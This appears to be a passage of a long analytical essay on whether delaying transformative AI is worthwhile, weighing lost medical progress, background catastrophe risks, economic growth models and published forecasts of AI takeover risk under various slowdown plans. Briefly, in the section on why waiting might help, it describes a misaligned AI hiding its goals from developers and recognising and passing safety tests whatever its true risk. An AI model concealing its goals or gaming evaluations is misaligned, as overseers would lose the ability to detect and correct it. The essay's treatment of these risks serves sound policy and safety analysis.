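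The record of AI-designed drugs so far fits Teslo's distinction. IntuitionLabs, a company that writes about AI in the drug industry, cites a 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Only about 40% passed phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, about the same as the usual rate. If these drugs did as well as average in phase 3, about 20% would get through all three phases, twice the 10% Teslo gives for drugs in general, but each would still spend just as long in trials.

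Jayanth, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, expects AI to improve the later trial phases too, partly by choosing better targets in the body. There is little evidence on this yet. IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. One of the closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, after trials in nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Psoriasis rarely kills anyone, so even an approval would provide little evidence about AI's effect on deaths.

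**Approval** depends more on institutions than on intelligence. Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. AI can draft the paperwork, but it can't make an agency accept a new kind of evidence. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density accepted as proof in osteoporosis trials, so that companies wouldn't have to wait for fractures. The science was ready, but the data was scattered among companies and nobody had much incentive to pay for the work. She also points to Australia, where an ethics committee can clear most early trials without a second review by the regulator. People in the industry told her that trials start about twice as fast there as in the United States. Other governments could adopt this system now, without waiting for better AI.

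**Manufacture** is the link with the least evidence. A reader of Piper's essay objected that designing the COVID vaccine took very little time, while testing, making and distributing it took years. Another reader replied that a hundred million tireless planners could have found spare factory capacity, trained workers and directed them in real time. That might well have helped, but people would still have had to build the additional factories needed.

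In poor countries, millions of people die of diseases that doctors elsewhere can already prevent or treat, because they lack money and clinics. Delaying AI delays drug trials, since a trial can't begin until the drug has been invented, but it doesn't necessarily delay clinics. Suppose a district will get its first working clinic in 2045 whatever happens with AI. A drug that arrives in 2041 will then save as many people there as one that arrives in 2040, so the year's delay causes no extra deaths in that district. If AI would make the district richer and bring the clinic forward, however, delaying AI would cause extra deaths there too.

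### What the experts' forecasts imply

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecasts 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. If both declines were steady, one extra year on the slow path before switching to the rapid one would add about 1.1 million deaths over almost three decades.

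Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered drugs would contribute much to the near-term fall, and said these diseases persist because of poverty and weak health systems. Several hoped that AI would reduce poverty itself. But the median expert expects rapid AI progress to more than double annual growth in rich countries, to 5% by 2050, while raising it in developing countries only from 4.4% in 2025 to about 6%.

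The panel expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be six years above its 2023 level if AI progress is slow and 16 years above it if progress is rapid. If the gains are spread evenly, each year on the slow path instead of the rapid one means about seven weeks less life expectancy for Americans. The forecasts also imply that medicine would improve about 2.7 times as fast under rapid AI progress.

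Amodei forecasts much larger gains than the panel does. He suggests that lifespans could double to 150 within the compressed century. The AI he envisions is broadly similar to the one in the panel's rapid scenario, so they disagree largely about what it could do for medicine. Some of his arithmetic is also optimistic by his own standard. He thinks cancer death rates could fall by 95% or more, but he notes that they have been falling by about 2% a year, and a hundred years at that pace would reduce them by 87%.

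Putting these speeds into the formula gives a range for how much disease and death would result from a year's delay. The figures assume that the launch succeeds, the gains last, and the world's population does not change.

| Eventual fall in yearly deaths | Speed of medical progress with AI | Lives lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | 10 times ordinary | 51 million |
| 50% | 10 times ordinary | 28 million |
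| 50% | 2.7 times ordinary | 19 million |
| 10% | 2.7 times ordinary | 4 million |

The top row uses Bostrom's assumption that everyone's mortality would drop to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The first column matters more than the second, but nobody has good evidence for it. The middle of the table seems a reasonable guess for an AI that is very good at medicine but only partly solves ageing, though even the bottom row is an enormous number of people.

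Forecasts of drug sales are of limited use in estimating the harm from delay. The same panel had earlier predicted what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from drugs discovered by AI. The most optimistic quarter of experts expected 50% by 2040 and the least optimistic quarter 10%, according to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025). But AI could discover half of all new drugs without patients getting more drugs, or getting them sooner, if it mainly did work that chemists would have done anyway.

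### Whether narrower tools could do the same

The most serious objection to all these numbers is that medicine may not need transformative AI. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against risks from advanced AI, makes this case in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. She argues that the AI that helps patients now consists of specialised models that scientists train on carefully chosen data. These models find breast cancers in scans, predict whether a compound will be toxic, and help surgeons judge whether they have removed all of a tumour. All of them could stay in use if the race to superintelligence were paused.

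Javorsky also doubts that intelligence is what medicine lacks. By some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, yet the number of new therapies has stayed roughly flat. There are already more scientists than laboratories can equip. She points out that companies are spending at least $540 billion in 2026 to pursue superintelligence, while the National Cancer Institute has $7.2 billion.

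The flat output of new therapies counts against Amodei's argument, but he could reply that more papers don't necessarily mean more talent, and that his case rests on a few great discoveries. The spending comparison is a weaker objection, because investors put money into AI to earn a return. If governments stopped them, most of that money would probably go to other profitable investments and very little to basic cancer research.

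It is also unclear how long the distinction between narrow and general AI will last. OpenAI's general models now do a job that specialised models used to do, but they still needed specialised models for part of the work, and RFdiffusion's published success rate was higher. For now, the protein results support Javorsky's position more than her opponents'. General AI has not produced many cures either, though the period Amodei's forecast covers may not have started. Piper (2026), in *Why hasn't AI cured cancer?*, asks where the promised scientific progress is, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries short.

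Specialised tools can also be dangerous. One reader of Piper's first essay pointed out that a model as fluent in viral genomes as GPT-4 was in English could threaten civilisation without being general.

How much the objection lowers the death toll of delay depends on what most limits the pace of research. Suppose narrow tools triple the speed of ordinary research, while transformative AI would multiply it by ten. If deaths would eventually be halved, a year's delay then causes about 22 million extra deaths instead of 28 million. But if slow trials, scarce data and poor funding hold both kinds of AI to a threefold speed-up, transformative AI adds nothing and a year's delay causes no extra deaths. Teslo's evidence about trials is therefore stronger support for the claim that narrow AI is enough than the successes of narrow tools are.

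Bostrom concedes that effective anti-ageing therapies developed without superintelligence could also push the best launch date back considerably. Even before such therapies existed, most people could reasonably wait 50 years for a much safer launch if they became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complains that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he models the progress of AI safety in great detail.

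That complaint is fair, and the expert panel's life-expectancy forecasts partly answer it. The forecast for slow AI progress leaves little room for a cure for ageing this century without transformative AI, but the forecast for rapid progress doesn't amount to a cure either.

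## Other dangers and stagnation in a world without transformative AI

The ten-year example used a background risk of 0.1% a year while humanity waits for transformative AI. Published estimates range from about that level down to nearly a hundredth of it.

### Estimates by cause

The 2022 tournament asked about each danger separately. Toby Ord had published his own estimates two years earlier in *The Precipice*, and Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists them beside the superforecasters' medians. Williams gives the specialists' medians on pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The specialists' median on nuclear war comes from a reader's comment on the institute's announcement of the results.

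| Cause | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Specialists: extinction by 2100 | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 3.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | – | 0.01% |

The specialists' figure for nuclear war is more than five times Ord's, even though his figures should be the highest because existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says he kept his estimate low partly because scientists know of no way that an all-out war with today's arsenals would kill everyone.

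The forecasters also disagree about which danger is worst. Superforecasters think nuclear war is seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to wipe out humanity, whereas Ord thinks an engineered pathogen is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The specialists' estimate of 1% for engineered pathogens does little to settle this, because it is the median of only seven people. They answered without debate because the organisers feared that discussing the question would spread dangerous ideas.

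Forecasters can use historical frequencies to estimate the risk of smaller disasters, but not of human extinction, which has never happened. Several tournament teams estimated from history that an epidemic kills more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every three centuries, which would make one 20 to 24% likely by 2100. Most forecasters gave lower probabilities because of modern medicine, and the superforecasters' median for natural pathogens was under 4%.

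We can put a tighter upper limit on the risk from natural dangers than on the risk from nuclear weapons, because humanity has survived natural dangers for much longer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. They based it on the history of large natural disasters and on how long other mammal species last. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and surviving that long rules out little except a yearly risk of several percent or more.

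### From century totals to yearly rates

If the probability of disaster over n years is p and the danger is the same every year, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

For small probabilities this is almost the same as dividing p by n. The tournament's forecasts cover about 78 years and Ord's cover 100.

Ord's four figures in the table add up to about 3.4%, but he puts the total risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten. Taking AI out leaves about 7.4%. Much of the difference between 3.4% and 7.4% comes from unforeseen dangers and a catch-all category that includes permanent totalitarian rule. Like the remainder from the tournament's totals, the 7.4% figure is only a rough guide to a world without transformative AI.

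| Source of the estimate | Yearly background risk | Risk over a ten-year wait | Chance of surviving 1,000 years at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, four causes added up | 0.001% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Specialists, three causes added up | 0.02% | 0.2% | 82% |
| Ord, everything except AI | 0.08% | 0.8% | 46% |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's assumption | 0.1% | 1% | 37% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner took their 0.1% from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. The number is widely cited, but it is not a forecast in the way the others are.

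In the ten-year example, waiting is worthwhile for humanity if it lowers the launch risk from 10% to 9.3% at Ord's rate of background risk, or to 9.98% at the superforecasters' rate. On any of these estimates, then, background risk is a weak reason to hurry when the delay is this long. That would be true even if the superforecasters' whole 1% total, which includes AI risk, came from other causes, since that is only 0.013% a year.

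Individual forecasts differ even more than the medians do. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts the tournament's answers into yearly rates and leaves out everyone who answered zero. Even with those answers excluded, one participant in twenty put the risk of nuclear extinction below about one in 11 million a year, roughly a hundredth of the superforecasters' median. Ord's numbers are also imprecise, and he warns in a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude.

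The risks have also changed since Ord published his figures. He thinks climate change has become less likely to cause an existential catastrophe, because emissions are well below the worst path scientists considered and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has narrowed its likely range for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thinks nuclear risk has gone up, because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire with no successor in sight, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, stopped funding it.

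His evidence on pandemics is mixed. Several COVID vaccines were ready within a year, whereas the fastest previous vaccine had taken ten. But governments spent little afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic, and scientists kept making pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He is hopeful about two defences that don't require transformative AI: cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown virus in wastewater.

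### Stagnation

Without transformative AI, progress might stagnate even if no disaster happens. New ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Countries have made up for this by training more researchers, which gets difficult once populations shrink. More than half of all countries already have too few births to keep their populations stable in the long run, and the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s. Charles Jones has shown that in standard models of growth, a shrinking population produces fewer and fewer new ideas until living standards level off. AI that could do research would make up for the shortage of human researchers.

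Stagnation would leave people poorer than they might have been. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a long plateau would also be dangerous, because humanity would spend centuries able to make terrible weapons but not yet able to defend itself against them. He compares humanity in that position to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who can't reach safety by stopping.

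How much this matters depends on the yearly risk during the plateau. Humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting a thousand years at Ord's rate, but would almost certainly last that long at the superforecasters' rate, in which case MacAskill's argument would have little force. The true rate on a plateau might be higher than either, because the forecasters assumed that medicine and other defences would keep improving. It might also be lower, since governments need no new technology to dismantle warheads or check who is ordering synthetic DNA.

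A ten-year delay to AI would fall far short of stagnation, since other research would continue and populations would hardly have begun to fall. Stagnation belongs among the risks of delay only if the delay lasts for generations or a temporary pause becomes permanent.

In *Astral Codex Ten's Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on a debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI about a 20% chance of destroying the world. Without AI, he sees a better than 50% chance that within 100 years we end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela". He thinks engineered pathogens are the most likely cause of death. If we avoid that, he expects some mixture of economic stagnation, authoritarian government and falling birth rates to impoverish the world.

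Alexander's 50% and 20% don't measure the same thing, because the 50% includes a poor and badly governed world, which could recover. He doesn't say how much of the 50% is extinction. Spread evenly over the century, 50% would be about 0.7% a year, close to the average person's annual risk of death, and launching AI immediately would then be better than waiting ten years even for humanity as a whole. But Alexander expects most of these problems to take a few generations to become critical, so a ten-year wait would carry much less than a tenth of that risk. He reaches roughly the same conclusion, favouring short, carefully designed pauses and worrying about a ban that never ends.

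### Faster growth as a route to safety

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner go further than MacAskill, and argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. Their simplest model assumes that the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Some levels of technology are more dangerous than others, and humanity has to pass through all of them. The total risk is then

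total risk = sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

and the probability of surviving for ever is e^(−total risk). Moving faster means spending fewer years at every level, so the total falls. If technology never becomes safe, the total is infinite and the speed makes no difference. Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because a constant yearly risk, however small, eventually catches up with everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

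A reader quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that the argument probably fails if the most dangerous period is dangerous enough. The argument still holds in this model, because humanity must get through that period sooner or later and is better off doing so quickly. But the objection is right for somebody who cares only about the next few decades, since if the worst years lie ahead, she can live out her life before they arrive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept in their conference slides that concern for the short term can justify slowing down. In the ten-year example, by contrast, the average living person had the stronger reason to hurry.

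So far the model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up some consumption to reduce risk:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy, with the rest spent on safety. With x fixed, better technology always makes the world more dangerous. A poor society accepts the danger because it badly needs the extra consumption. As people get richer, another car or holiday matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve. The dangerous period around the peak is the time of perils.

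Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on the utility curvature γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is above 1, humanity has some chance of surviving forever. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is eventually certain, because extra consumption stays attractive enough that people keep taking risks to get it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a typical estimate.

In their worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. They calculate that if technology suddenly jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip about 1.1% of risk and its chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. This gain is small compared with the ten-year example, where waiting lowered the launch risk by five percentage points. Someone who accepts the whole model can still want to delay AI if the delay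 makes the launch safer by more than about one percentage point.

The argument also requires every kind of technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology. The yearly risk is A ÷ (1 + t)², where t is years from now. Humanity has a 14% chance of surviving forever if technology A grows with the square root of (1 + t), but no chance if A grows with the 1.5th power. This example may describe AI better if safety research needs years of work that faster AI development doesn't shorten.

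### When inventing things is the danger

A model in which danger comes from living with a technology doesn't capture the danger of introducing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat this launch risk separately, by letting the yearly risk depend on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta).

If ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed risk no matter when it happens. A machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone is equally dangerous in 2035 and in 2045, so speed doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is above 1, inventions are more dangerous when they come close together, so going faster adds to the risk. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces it. For any ζ above zero, the safest course is to stop inventing for good, since nobody then runs the dangerous experiments.

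A government that responds sensibly changes the threshold. Once it has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk so long as

ζ < 1 + β ÷ (γ − 1)

With the values from the worked example, the limit is 5. Near that limit, doubling the pace of invention would multiply the yearly danger by about 32 before the government reacted, yet going faster would still be safer overall. This result is hard to believe, and it assumes that one safety measure can protect against any number of experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that monitoring waste water for new viruses fits this assumption but safety equipment in each laboratory doesn't. They call the exercise "in no sense a thorough study".

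Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version of their paper that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high. But they also say that faster growth raises the risk from new inventions whenever experiments are more dangerous together than apart. *2PM's Strategy (2026)*, an article for business readers, quotes that passage but overstates the paper's conclusion, taking it to mean that slowing down is safer only under extremely narrow conditions.

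The most useful result for transformative AI comes from the simple case in which ζ is 1. Launching ten years earlier then leaves the launch risk unchanged and removes ten years of background risk, so earlier is better. The result reverses if the same launch becomes safer over time, which the model has no term for.

### Whether the perils end

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we are in a time of perils. In his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, as Harris summarises it, the hypothesis is that a dangerous period of less than 50 centuries will give way to a lasting risk below 1% a century. Thorstad considers three reasons for believing this, one of which is that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. He finds that nobody has made this idea precise enough to support the conclusion. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids but not much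 against engineered pathogens or hostile AI, since these could follow the settlers.

He considers the Kuznets curve the best of the three, but objects that Aschenbrenner's original 2020 version makes risk grow with consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from technology. He also objects to its assumptions that enough spending on safety will work and that real governments will behave as well as ideal ones.

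Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers him, and on the first point it does, because the risk now rises directly with technology. But the model still relies on the assumption that safety spending works, through the condition that β is larger than α. Under this condition, a society could always make itself safer by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety. If the condition is false, only giving up consumption altogether would save it. Nobody knows whether the condition holds for engineered pathogens, and several forecasters in the tournament thought it would be easier to create dangerous pathogens than to defend against them.

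The objection about real governments is harder to answer. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, also raises it in a comment quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He objects that the model treats safety policy as the decision of one world authority weighing consumption against danger. Actual governments compete, and each bears all the losses from its own restraint while sharing the benefit with everyone else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad enough policy could cancel or reverse their result.

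If Thorstad is right, the impersonal case for patience also weakens. Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay, but he assumed a future lasting billions of years. If Ord's yearly rate of 0.08% continued forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,300 more years, and one percentage point of that is 13 years. Even on the impersonal view, a ten-year delay would then need a real improvement in safety to justify it.

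Thorstad's paper mentions advanced AI only in a footnote. One reader of Harris's summary complained that AI is the main reason most people believe the perils will end. Another replied that an AI which fixes everything for ever is "severely unproven".

### Whether AI would remove the other dangers

For an early launch to protect humanity from other dangers, the AI has to reduce them for good. Roughly,

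background risk added by delay ≈ years of delay × (yearly risk before launch − yearly risk in the long run after it)

Suppose transformative AI halves the background risk for 30 years, and then new weapons bring it back to the old level. Deploying AI ten years earlier would make the lower-risk period start sooner but last no longer, so the total risk would stay the same. If AI instead halves the risk permanently, each ten years of delay adds 0.4 percentage points to the total risk at Ord's rate, and less than 0.01 at the superforecasters' rate.

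The reduction in risk also depends on which danger the AI removes. Better vaccines and early detection could plausibly end the threat from pandemics. That would remove nearly half of the non-AI risk by Ord's estimates, but only about 13% by the superforecasters', who attribute most of that risk to nuclear war. Ord thinks nuclear risk has risen because of an invasion, a failing treaty and a lack of funding for arms control, and more capable AI wouldn't obviously fix any of these.

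An AI could perhaps keep the peace by force, or monitor every laboratory on Earth. But whoever controlled it might hold power permanently, which Ord would also count as an existential catastrophe. Quintin Pope, a participant in the debate that Astral Codex Ten covers, considers this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI.

AI may make a danger worse long before it can remove it. Ord points out that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but that language models increase the number who could. In a survey of biology and biosecurity experts that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025, the median expert gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after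 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested that it already had.

Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% adds up to a 3% chance of such an epidemic, and an annual risk of 1.5% adds up to a 14% chance. These epidemics would be far too small to threaten the species, but the fivefold increase in annual risk is the best available measure of how AI short of the transformative level affects this danger. The increase is consistent with the forecasts of the institute's 2026 panel, which gave no sign that faster AI progress would make other catastrophes less likely.

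This evidence can support either side of the argument about delay. A pause that began now would leave the world at a point where AI already helps attackers but has not yet transformed defence, so the background risk during the pause would be higher than older forecasts suggest. But the experts in the 2025 survey thought that safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would together bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4%. Governments could introduce both measures during a pause, since neither requires transformative AI.

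## How much safety a delay buys

The ten-year example assumed that launch risk would fall from 10% to 5%. In that example, waiting is worthwhile for humanity if launch risk falls by at least 1% a year, and for the average person alive today if it falls by about 12% a year. (These falls are proportional, so a 12% fall takes a 10% risk down to 8.8%.) Every timing model depends on this rate of safety progress, and nobody has measured it. Forecasters have records of deaths from disease, but they can't compare early and late launches because nobody has yet launched a transformative AI. The available estimates are the judgements of a few people, most of whom worked on the same plan for slowing AI down.

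### Why waiting might make a launch safer

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explained to Luisa Rodriguez in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) why he thinks a few months of this research won't be enough. A capable system with the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer needs to, so developers can't find the fault by testing and fix it as they would an ordinary bug. They may have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and restart training with a different design. Safe systems may also take longer to build.

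Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the AI safety problem even in ten years. He thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a billion honest AI researchers, each as able as a human and a hundred times as fast. If he is right, the rate of safety progress depends on which AI systems exist during the delay. A ban that froze AI at today's level would leave most of the research to humans. A delay just short of superintelligence would allow far more progress, provided that people could trust the AI researchers. Making AI trustworthy is part of the problem those researchers would be working on.

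Researchers can also test a system once they have built it, which is one reason Bostrom expects late delays to be worth more than early ones. Testing doesn't make a system safer, but it helps people decide whether to launch. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A handful of tests will hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, but they will quickly expose a system with a 95% risk. If Kokotajlo is right about hidden goals, real tests could be less informative than the model's, since a system that recognised a test could pass it whatever its true risk.

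Governments could also use the time. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During those years companies publish almost all their AI research, so that competitors and outside auditors can spot dangerous practices. A delay would add very little safety if nobody hired auditors or funded research during it.

### What the forecasts imply

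*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations with decreasing political will. Under Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and under Plan C, a leading company uses up its lead of two to nine months. Under Plan D, only a small team inside a company works on safety, with limited computing power, and under Plan E, hardly anyone does. Greenblatt puts the risk of AI systems taking control from people at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

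If takeover risk falls from 75% to 7% over ten years, it falls by an average of 21% a year. But this rate reflects both more time and more safety effort, because Plan E lacks both. For *AI 2040*, which he later co-wrote, Greenblatt put the takeover risk at 45% in a race where companies spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. A fall from 45% to 7% over ten years would average 17% a year.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports estimates by Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors, who compared several ways of slowing down. "Takeoff" here means the time between AI that fully automates programming and AI that could take over the world.

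| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% |
| Leading company uses part of its lead | 1.1 years | 60% |
| Domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% |
| Sabotage of China's programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% |
| Verified slowdown agreed with China | 6 years | 28% |

The verified slowdown lengthens the takeoff by five years and cuts the risk from 75% to 28%, which means the risk falls by 18% of its level each year. But superintelligence arrives ten years late in the scenario, and over ten years the same reduction is only 9% a year. If the risk of launching today is 10%, waiting ten years is better for the average person at the 18% rate, but launching now is slightly better at the 9% rate.

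The right count depends on when the benefits arrive. In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, compared with late 2030 if the race continues. If AI at that level can find most of the cures, patients wait about five extra years and 18% is the fairer figure, but if the cures need superintelligence, patients wait ten extra years.

In Lifland's estimates, time also seems to be only part of what lowers the risk. When the leading company uses part of its lead, the takeoff lasts about five weeks longer and the risk drops by 15 percentage points. Five extra weeks can't plausibly explain a drop that large, so he must be crediting the company's extra effort. Compared with domestic regulation, sabotage lengthens the takeoff by up to a year and a half but lowers the risk by only five points.

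Safety research has sharply diminishing returns in these estimates. The verified slowdown would provide a million researcher-years of safety work, while the race would provide only 200. This 5,000-fold increase in research lowers the risk by less than two-thirds, or about 8% for each doubling. Lifland may think that later research achieves much less than earlier research, or that no amount of research can remove some of the danger.

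Kokotajlo is more pessimistic about the race, which he gives a 90% chance of ending in takeover. He told Rodriguez that even a slowdown would carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. If takeover and total catastrophe are the same kind of event, his estimates imply that risk falls by 16% a year over a ten-year delay. The individual authors' estimates of takeover risk under a slowdown ranged from 19% to 30%, well above the 7% that Greenblatt had given a year earlier for a similar plan. Going from Greenblatt's 45% to the authors' lowest estimate, 19%, over ten years would require risk to fall by only 8% a year.

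| Estimate | Risk without the delay | Risk with it | Years | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, from almost no effort | 75% | 7% | 10 | 21% |
| Greenblatt, from a race with some effort | 45% | 7% | 10 | 17% |
| Lifland, extra years of takeoff | 75% | 28% | 5 | 18% |
| Lifland, delay to superintelligence | 75% | 28% | 10 | 9% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 15% | 10 | 16% |
| The invented ten-year example | 10% | 5% | 10 | 7% |

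The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence, because all three men wrote *AI 2040* and recommend the slowdown. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, though he is confident that the slowdown is better than racing, sabotage or a short pause by one company.

The rate at which launch risk falls hardly matters to people this worried. If the risk is 75% today, the average person gains from a ten-year wait as long as it drops to 73% or lower. The rate matters much more to someone who thinks launch risk is about 10%, and she could go wrong by using an estimate from people who start at 75%. She presumably thinks alignment is easier than they do. That could mean a little more work would solve it, or that the remaining 10% comes from things like misuse and war, which alignment research doesn't address.

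AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives another purely illustrative comparison, in which domestic regulation cuts the takeover risk from 75% to about 40% by limiting each of three companies to roughly a 1% risk per month. At exactly 1% per company, the total risk would reach 40% in 17 months, and a full-speed takeoff in the same example lasts about as long, at a year and a half. On those figures, nearly all the gain comes from making companies more careful rather than from delaying them.

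### How a pause could make things worse

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides postponing the benefits. Several concern who builds the technology. Research could move underground or to less cooperative countries. If a ban exempted national security, armed forces would take over the work, and they would be more interested in weapons and less open. Countries that signed a treaty might cheat, or go to war over accusations of cheating, and the campaign could convince governments that AI is worth racing to build.

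Advocates of a slowdown have a fairly good answer to the worry that China would catch up. The AI Futures Project argues that restricting American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced algorithms to steal. Cheating would be hard to hide because most AI chips sit in large data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the project's estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. These estimates are reassuring for a ten-year pause but not for a fifty-year one, and they assume that dangerous AI will still need enormous computing power.

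**Unused computing power** is a separate danger. If training stops while factories keep making chips, whoever starts again can move much faster than before. Kokotajlo thinks that a race restarted after a failed agreement could have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. His group proposes making the build-up reversible. Each country would hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or America would build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without attacking its homeland. Kyle Corbitt, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't see Canadian voters agreeing to this.

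Destroying data centres also wouldn't erase better algorithms discovered in the meantime. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that if researchers keep publishing, somebody will probably find a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of computing power. The scenario deliberately holds back algorithms and lets computing power grow. A contributor to the project would prefer the reverse, and guesses that tight limits on computing power alone could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. If the first commenter is right, that delay would end suddenly.

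Bostrom also has political worries. People may decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. If warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite against their critics and push their safety researchers aside. Bostrom admits that companies and governments could instead fund more safety work because they find it more acceptable than a pause. So far the companies' staff have not united against critics. According to IFP, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

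Bostrom imagines regulation failing either because compliance paperwork crowds out real safety work or because enforcement pushes the world towards totalitarianism. *AI 2040* tries to avoid totalitarianism by having each country regulate its own companies while the others check the results, with no single world regulator. The AI Futures Project concedes that a government could use rules based on subjective risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes. A fixed limit on computing power is harder to abuse this way because it applies to every company equally.

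Bostrom also worries that a pause might cause a recession and leave people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth. Advocates reply that existing models would stay in use. This reply addresses the recession worry reasonably well, even for readers who don't believe the scenario's forecast of 50% economic growth in one year.

His most original argument is that a short pause might become permanent. A swimmer who hates cold water can decide every minute to get in a minute later. Officials might keep postponing a launch in the same way, particularly if the people in office are always neither very old nor very ill and so can wait. Astral Codex Ten raises the opposite concern, that agreements don't last. The nuclear arms treaties between America and Russia ended in 2026 after a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The designers of a pause would have to guard against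 both early collapse and indefinite extension.

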